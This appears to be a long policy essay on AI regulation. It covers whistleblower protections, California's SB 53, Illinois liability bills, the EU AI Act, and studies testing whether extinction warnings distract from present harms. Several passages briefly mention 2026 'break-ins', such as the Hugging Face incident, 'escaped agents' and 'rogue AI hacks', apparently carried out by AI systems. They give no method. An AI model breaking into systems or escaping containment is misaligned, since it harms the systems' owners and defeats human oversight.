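Employees often learn about a danger before anyone outside the company can. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*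 that ordinary whistleblower laws could not help them, because those laws protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill in May 2025 that would fill this gap. It would protect people working on AI who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that support it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues also support it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), but point out that Grassley's original bill could leave out evaluators who test models under contract and employees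 who report violations of state AI laws.

A protection prompted by fears of catastrophe could in this way help people with more ordinary concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. A warning about children's safety might well meet Grassley's standard but probably not California's, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as protecting safety disclosures only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the California law protects. Critics can therefore argue that a law written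 for people who warn of catastrophe fails to protect employees who know about smaller, likelier harms.

The other difficulty is that companies still appear to punish employees. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

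Koch (2026), writing with former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner and whistleblower advocate Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites the firings as a reason for binding law. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the promise "morally binding". The three writers fear what AI might do and do not trust OpenAI to report it. They note that OpenAI disclosed the July break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on a model in place until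 independent oversight existed.

Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner all testified at the New York hearing, where insiders called for greater oversight, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, said whistleblowers are "why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". This gives them too much credit, since executives had been describing those dangers for years and Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. But insiders can tell legislators which of its executives' promises a company is keeping, and that is more useful than another general warning.

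### Institutions that can do more than one job

An organisation that exists to prevent catastrophes can also investigate lesser harms. METR tests whether models have dangerous abilities, but it also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody, and published a detailed report in late August 2026. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wrote that risk assessments, outside scrutiny and monitoring after release would also suit the ordinary models of 2023, and that governments could encourage testing for areas such as health care and hiring. An office that receives reports of escaped agents could in principle also receive reports of chatbots that encourage self-harm.

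Much depends on how officials set these institutions up. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen other contributors (2026), argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Critics doubt that the institutions will automatically be used for harms other than catastrophes. They argue that an evaluator who can test for biological weapons may know nothing about housing discrimination, and that a law limited to catastrophes gives officials no reason to hire someone who does. At the New York hearing, a lawyer from the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked the Council to address the AI harms already affecting New Yorkers.

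### Whether the warnings cause what critics blame on them

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) challenge the critics' claim that the warnings distract from present harms in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 letter, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, technology executives dominate policy debates while promoting self-regulation, companies steer discussion towards future risks, and politicians legislate for future systems. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. For each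 effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the increase and the fear of catastrophe, and some of the money could pay for work on present problems.

Corporate dominance is the effect most relevant to the charge of capture. Executives are prominent in AI policy, although academics and politicians also signed the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy on their own products while downplaying the risks. Wealth and access are therefore enough to explain why legislators listen to Altman. Critics have to show that catastrophic warnings give him influence he would otherwise lack, because he could have influence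 and give warnings without one causing the other. Kayser-Bril's history also begins with tobacco executives, but he takes their contrast with AI executives as evidence of a new strategy, while Swoboda and colleagues see an old kind of power that never depended on such a strategy.

They find little evidence that companies steer discussion away from present harms. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They admit that very abstract talk about future systems could distract people if it also played down current harms. But they consider this strategy risky for a company, because it might frighten officials into regulating the company sooner.

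Their evidence about politicians has held up less well. They cite Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. A year later he signed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, so the claim that politicians decline to legislate for catastrophes is no longer true. The new law doesn't show that politicians neglected other issues in the meantime.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported", which is fair given the evidence they consider but doesn't show that the claims are false. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings, but the warnings may still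 have brought in more investment.

### The same test for defenders

People who credit the warnings with new laws have to meet the same standard. ChatGPT could have led to both the warnings and the laws, just as Swoboda and colleagues think it led to both the warnings and the investment. After July 2026, the break-ins are another possible cause. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, following the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking to add language on containing AI systems to a federal bill by August, before Coxon resigned.

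Coxon's resignation shows how easily people can give a warning too much credit. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his letter with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate together on one bill, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. This seems to be the bill on "catastrophic risks" that Ted Cruz said he was writing with John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Thune had said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so a letter posted in September cannot have started it.

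Coxon did have some effect. Reuters found that lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier statements by AI employees, and that those who reacted included some who rarely spoke forcefully about AI. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. But *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that their leaders showed little urgency and that the House had only four more days in session before the election. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Some Republicans were openly hostile, and Senator Bernie Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*).

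A law's contents are better evidence of the warnings' influence than its timing. Someone worried only about deepfakes or biased hiring would have had no reason to write a law about events that kill more than 50 people, so the warnings very probably shaped what SB 53 covers. Without them, California might have passed no law on frontier developers, as defenders of the warnings believe, or a broader one that also covered ordinary injuries.

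## What would count as evidence for either view

Both sides can read almost anything an AI company does as evidence for their view. If Anthropic supports a safety bill, critics can say it wants to burden its rivals, and if it opposes one, they can say it wants no rules at all. Defenders of the warnings can treat support as a sign of sincerity and opposition as a sign that the bill is tough. To avoid this, each side needs to say beforehand what it expects to find in the public record and what would count against its view.

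### The standard of proof for capture

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many commentators blamed captured regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that few of them had solid evidence. They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging it should do three things:

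- say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to dispute it;
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted;
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Showing that a company benefits from a rule isn't enough, because nearly every rule benefits somebody. Motive isn't enough either. Carpenter and Moss imagine neighbours who hear a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before the father's murder. The argument makes the son a suspect, but no court should convict him on that alone.

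Even a frank private letter may not be enough to show that an industry has captured its regulator. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator, because the commission could be "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted, not what the commission did. Similarly, an email in which an AI executive hoped that licensing would keep out start-ups would not show whether it did.

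Stigler had in mind rules that keep competitors out, which is also what Sacks fears. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies make regulation weaker than the public interest requires. This is closer to what Stoller and Merchant fear. One way to weaken regulation is pre-emption, where a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators used pre-emption to stop states from applying their mortgage laws to federally supervised lenders.

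Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, an industry has reduced the benefits of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely. Proving that OpenAI weakened a safety law therefore does not prove that the law is worthless.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in New Rambler Review, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, Erickson's example of a captured regulator, probably comes closest to meeting it, but they still find it hard to prove the airlines' intent and action. They accept that they may miss some real cases of capture because they think false accusations are much more common.

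AI makes the public interest especially hard to define. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 and found 14 different goals for regulation, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. For comparing laws, a modest definition is enough: the public gains when developers must answer for more of the harm they might cause, and loses when they must answer for less. Someone who thinks the innovation lost to regulation outweighs the harm it prevents will reject this definition.

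Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab set a lower bar. They examined 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, but many of these are ways of influencing a debate, which can fail. The arguments that most often accompanied the influence were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. None of these is a warning of catastrophe, so even if AI companies have captured policy, critics of catastrophic warnings still have to show that the companies used those warnings to do it.

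### Predictions that can fail

The table sets out what each side should expect to find. Critics need two columns because they fear two opposite kinds of capture.

| Record | If the warnings help incumbents shut out rivals | If the warnings help incumbents get weak rules | If the warnings bring stricter oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | Costly licences or audits apply to developers of every size | Duties stop at disclosure, thresholds leave out present harms, and people lose existing rights to sue | The largest developers face outside checks, orders to stop or penalties, and existing rights survive |
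| Bills | Incumbents ask for broader coverage and costlier duties | Incumbents' amendments remove penalties, audits or liability, or add pre-emption | Sponsors who cite the warnings add duties that incumbents oppose |
| Lobbying filings | Incumbents lobby for licensing while start-ups lobby against it | Incumbents praise safety bills in public and lobby against liability or state laws | Incumbents spend heavily against bills that the warnings inspired |
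| Lawsuits | Safety rules become a weapon against smaller developers | Developers defeat victims' claims by pointing to their compliance with a safety law | Plaintiffs use developers' warnings and safety reports as evidence, including in cases about present harms |
| Enforcement | Fines and orders fall mainly on small or new companies | Agencies do nothing, or pursue only missing paperwork | Agencies investigate and punish the largest developers |

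A critic who would accept either of the first two columns as proof of capture has not made a prediction. Both sides could also be wrong. If legislators who never mention catastrophe write much the same laws as those who mention it constantly, the warnings probably made little difference.

Changes to a bill as it moves through a legislature are especially useful evidence, because they show what somebody wanted to remove. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 "was weakened after tech industry lobbying" and lost safety and liability provisions. That fits the column on weak rules. But the lobbying may not have caused the cuts, because the bill's supporters also needed Governor Newsom to sign it, and he had vetoed its predecessor. If lobbying did cause them, this is evidence against the lobbyists rather than the warnings, since Encode,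 which co-sponsored the bill, was one of the groups warning about catastrophic risks.

### Four questions for every case

Predictions about whole categories of records can hide what happened in a particular case. The same four questions apply to any statute, bill or lawsuit:

1. Did catastrophic warnings demonstrably contribute to it?
2. Which step of the accountability scale changed: disclosure, outside checking, power to stop a model, penalties or compensation?
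3. Did the burden fall on incumbents or on smaller rivals?
4. Did the public lose any other protection in exchange?

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, shows why the last question matters. It would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms". In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) describes these as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, the protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model.

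OpenAI supported the bill, saying this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whether or not they were at fault. Victims would find it very hard to prove an AI company had acted intentionally.

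Fear of catastrophe very probably shaped what SB 3444 covers, since its critical harms include those involving biological and nuclear weapons. The bill would increase disclosure, although Munis found no way to enforce the requirement to publish a safety plan. In exchange, people injured in the worst disasters would lose most of their chance of compensation. Smaller rivals would bear almost no burden, because the bill concerns frontier developers. The bill therefore fits the fear of weak rules well, but it gives little support to the fear that rules will block competition.

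OpenAI's support for the bill still falls short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. OpenAI acted in its own interest, but a bill doesn't change policy unless it passes, and the experts Munis consulted in April thought this one was unlikely to. The disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic also makes it risky to treat "incumbents" as one company when predicting what they want.

### Necessary and nearly decisive evidence

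Answering the question about whether the warnings contributed means explaining a single event, such as the passage of one law. Political scientists call their method for this process tracing. They work out what should have happened at each stage if an explanation is right, and then look for evidence that it did. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests, which differ in how much a piece of evidence can prove:

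- A *straw in the wind* makes an explanation slightly more or less likely.
- A *hoop test* looks for something that must be true if the explanation is right. Failing it eliminates the explanation, but passing it proves little.
- A *smoking gun* strongly confirms an explanation. If nobody finds one, the explanation is only somewhat weaker.
- A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Single pieces of evidence rarely do this in social science.

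Timing can rule out the claim that a warning started work on a bill. Jacob Coxon's resignation letter, for example, can't have started work on the Senate bill on catastrophic risks, because John Thune was already working on it before the letter came out. The letter could still have won the bill more support, but that would need separate evidence.

Very strong evidence for the critics might be an email in which a developer's lobbyist sends a legislator the text of a licensing rule, explains that start-ups could not afford to comply, and advises the legislator to defend it by talking about biological weapons. If the legislature then passed the rule word for word, it would be very hard to argue that the warnings had simply brought stricter oversight. Together, the email and the law would be stronger evidence than Olney's letter because they would connect the company's intention with an enacted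 law.

Critics are unlikely to find such an email even if one exists. Wei and colleagues chose to interview experts partly because most information about industry influence is not public. The failure to find an email should therefore offer little reassurance.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Much of the evidence people cite about AI companies is closer to a straw in the wind. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think researchers don't need the four named tests, because evidence always supports an explanation to some degree. They recommend asking how probable the evidence would be under each explanation and then applying Bayes' rule:

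odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the capture view is right ÷ its probability if the oversight view is right)

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives each view a 50% chance of being right, then learns that a leading developer has endorsed a safety bill. They think the developer had a 70% chance of doing this if the capture view is right, because the bill might hurt rivals, and a 60% chance if the oversight view is right, because a worried company would often support safety rules too. The odds for the capture view are now 70 to 60, so the endorsement is very weak evidence, raising their belief in that view from 50% to only about 54%.

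They can learn more from a more specific observation. Suppose that, among developers endorsing a safety bill, the probability of supporting disclosure but opposing liability is 0.8 on the capture view and 0.4 on the oversight view. From even odds, observing this combination gives odds of 2 to 1 for the capture view, or a belief of about 67%. Someone who also counted the endorsement would multiply 1.17 by 2 and reach 70%. They can do this only because the 0.8 and 0.4 are probabilities among developers who endorsed the bill. Otherwise they might count the same evidence twice.

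A defender of the warnings might object that 0.4 is too low, because almost any company dislikes being sued, including one that sincerely fears its own product and wants strict inspections. Raising the 0.4 to 0.7 would mean that the same observation moves belief from even odds to only about 53%. Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers are partly arbitrary, but they think the exercise helps people find exactly where they disagree. Here the disagreement is about how a company that favoured strict oversight would approach liability, and a researcher could look for evidence on that.

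The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two views is right. Collier warns in a 2019 addendum to his article that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. These two might both be right, because the warnings could produce a useful reporting law and also help incumbents avoid lawsuits. When two causes may both be at work, Fairfield and Charman suggest dividing the possibilities more finely, from almost entirely one cause to almost entirely the other. For AI, the possibilities would also need to include the warnings having had little effect. The 67% therefore applies only to a choice between two simplified accounts, and is not the probability that warnings of catastrophe do more harm than good.

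### Obstacles to a firm answer

The largest obstacle is the lack of a comparison group. The warnings of 2023 reached legislators almost everywhere at about the same time, so nobody can compare California with an otherwise identical state that got ChatGPT but never heard of extinction risk. Laws on other AI problems are a poor substitute. California's laws on deepfakes, for example, don't show that it would have regulated OpenAI's most capable models without the warnings. Older technologies that met similar warnings can help a little, although they developed in different industries and political conditions.

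ChatGPT's spread and the break-ins of 2026 could also have produced some of the same laws. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes how Newsom, facing alarm over the incidents, revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. The warnings had not persuaded him to sign it then, which suggests that the break-ins made the difference. But LAist published this on 18 September, ten days after Coxon's resignation and six days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the new warnings may have contributed too. The older warnings also contributed indirectly, because people worried about catastrophe had written the proposals Newsom revived.

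Laws on frontier AI are also too new to have much of an enforcement record. Those in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure, so their value depends heavily on what officials do with the information. According to the November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, California still had important choices to make about implementing SB 53 more than a year after it passed. If officials impose few fines in the first years, this could mean that companies are complying, that the agencies are weak, or that the agencies have only just started.

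Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in, an early test of the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both the vetoed bill and SB 53, called this omission a mistake. This is good evidence of a gap in the law. Critics would need to know who wanted the narrower wording, and why, before calling it evidence of capture.

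Finally, warnings might strengthen one step of the accountability scale while weakening another. For example, they might lead to a law that requires audits but protects audited companies from lawsuits. Someone who mainly fears extinction might accept this trade-off, but the parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot probably would not. Combining the steps into a single score would hide this disagreement, so it is better to record each gain and loss separately.

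Legislators don't have to make that bargain. The Illinois bill that Anthropic supported instead, SB 3261, would require developers to publish a safety and child-protection plan and set up a system for reporting catastrophic risks. It would also make them liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

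## Do catastrophic warnings draw attention and law away from present harms?

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction could mean that it makes the public worry less about present harms, or that it leads legislators to do less about them. Researchers can test the first claim with an experiment that shows warnings to some people and not to others. They cannot run such an experiment on a legislature, and the best evidence on legislators comes from the European Union, where a single law covers both the most capable models and everyday uses of AI such as hiring.

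### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

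Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read five about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

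In the first experiment, participants then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three ratings.

As expected, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines would have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

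| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
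| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjusted values account for the number of hypotheses tested. By that standard, only the first row shows a clear effect, and it goes against the distraction claim, because people who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

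The sixth row is the only result that favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in that experiment was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so the earlier drop was probably a fluke or specific to the second experiment.

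People also began with more concern about immediate harms. In the third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They thought both kinds of harm would have about equal impact.

The design has two relevant limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas the public has heard these warnings for years. They also rated each danger separately, so they could give both a high score, while editors with limited space and committees with limited time have to choose. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the dangers and offered them a petition to sign, but their published test of distraction uses only the three ratings.

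The article's title therefore overstates the finding a little, as does its discussion section, which says without qualification that reading about existential risks does not reduce concern for immediate harms. The results section ends more cautiously, reporting no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes is similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The evidence still counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about biased software.

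Long-running polls show a similar pattern. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to TechSpot (2026). The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% to 71% in two years. The warnings did not stop worry about jobs from growing, though it might have grown faster without them.

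### Which messages move people to act

People can worry about a danger without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) set out to find which dangers would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, it tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Respondents therefore had to choose between dangers, which the Zurich ratings did not require.

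Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about existential risk did worst. They ranked last or second to last among most groups, and fourth out of six even among people aged 18 to 24.

The method can rank messages but can't show whether any of them would lead people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, which shows how much wording can matter.

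Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has come closer to measuring action. It proposed the research because so few people who worry about AI do anything about it. In its randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

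Google searches fit these results. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but remained very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of Adam Raine's suicide and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI. A present harm seems to have interested people in regulation after two years of catastrophic warnings had not.

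Campaigners sometimes go further and say that the warnings are losing their effect on the public, but the figure they cite deserves little weight. They say the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. That figure does not appear among the main findings announced for the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. The fieldwork took place in June 2025, so showing a fall over two years would require an earlier poll with comparable questions. Four months after the findings were announced, Trippenbach and Scala, who work for Seismic, wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls.

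All of this research came before the break-ins of July 2026, which may have changed how people hear the warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from that summer, in which Americans turned a dial to react to a script as they listened. The first script, in late July, cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard, and the dangers no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

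In the first round, participants supported specific rules, such as government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The groups were small, and Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for regulation. But if the finding holds more widely, warnings of catastrophe create less public demand for rules than either their defenders or their critics suppose.

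Because the warnings persuade so few people to act, they can also hardly have diverted much public effort from chatbots or discrimination. They could still have wasted the effort of the campaigners who spread them, and Trippenbach and colleagues, who fear extinction themselves, think this has happened. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children first, hoping that the resulting audits, testing and liability rules will also help to prevent catastrophes. Critics of the warnings want many of the same rules.

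### Money and legislation after 2023

Even if the public could worry about both catastrophe and present harms, foundations and legislators have limited money and time, so the warnings might have crowded out some of their other work. Early evidence from after the spring of 2023 gave little sign of this. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, Ford gave it $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also increased its annual support for the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of the warnings. On 1 November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

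Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of these grants were probably in progress before anyone signed the extinction statement. The foundations might also have given more in a year with fewer warnings of catastrophe. But the sudden loss of funding that some critics feared did not happen.

The evidence from governments is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park days later did give more attention to catastrophe. Three of its four roundtables on risks concerned subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with bias and misinformation, and that a summit should concentrate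 on dangers that cross borders.

That defence depends on governments then doing the other work. Britain did later extend its Online Safety Act to AI chatbots, after people used Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, to produce intimate images of others without their consent. In the United States, Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 131 state laws on AI passed in 2024, up from 49 in 2023. None of them was a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, since California passed the first of those in 2025. The count doesn't distinguish trivial laws from important ones, but it makes it hard to argue that concern about extinction has kept legislatures from passing laws on anything else.

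### One European law with both kinds of rule

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT and the best-known warnings. The proposal sorted uses of AI by how much harm they could do. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT and Gemini. The finished law therefore has separate duties for developers of the most capable models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk", and for "high-risk" uses, where a mistake can deprive somebody of a job or a loan.

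| | General-purpose models with systemic risk | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of the most capable models | Suppliers of the systems, and the employers, banks and others that use them |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Manage risks, check the data, keep records, ensure human oversight |
| Who enforces them | The Commission's AI Office | Mainly national authorities |
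| Enforceable from | August 2026 | December 2027, originally August 2026 |
| Highest fine for large companies | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

Lawmakers kept the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses when they added the chapter on general-purpose models. People who did not fear extinction also wanted these models covered. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, whose researchers have been among the strongest critics of catastrophic warnings, published a statement urging the EU not to leave general-purpose models out of the Act. The signatories, including Gebru, argued that a bias built into such a model would spread to every product that used it, and that the model's developer should answer for that.

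The first parts of the Act to apply, in February 2025, also addressed present harms. They banned practices such as social scoring and using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, with a few exceptions.

The critics have better evidence in the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the new chapter. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights, but the code names only four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Earlier drafts also listed large-scale discrimination, but the drafters removed it. Developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers.

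The EU code's list of harms had included both catastrophic harms and discrimination, but the drafters kept the catastrophic harms and removed discrimination. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, was among the experts who led the drafting, but this does not show that he wanted the change or that fear of catastrophe caused it. Developers were lobbying for a lighter code at the time, and the drafters could reasonably have thought that discrimination in hiring and lending belonged under the rules on high-risk uses, which the EU later postponed.

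### What the digital omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, in a package known as the digital omnibus. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the resulting regulation delayed the rules for hiring, credit and most other high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Another group of high-risk systems has until August 2028. The duties remain, including those on risk management, data and human oversight. The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

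The delay could leave some people unprotected for more than 16 months. The 2024 text exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules began to apply, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. If that exemption moved with the deadline, a company that starts selling biased hiring software in 2027 may escape the rules for years.

European companies had asked for more than they got. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had become a guide for the Commission, recommended pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer.

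The Commission also gave a practical reason. The technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules. Parliament adopted the changes in June 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) reports that the language around them was about "simplification", "burden reduction" and competitiveness. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

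None of these reasons concerns extinction. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere cannot have influenced the vote either, because OpenAI disclosed them a month after it.

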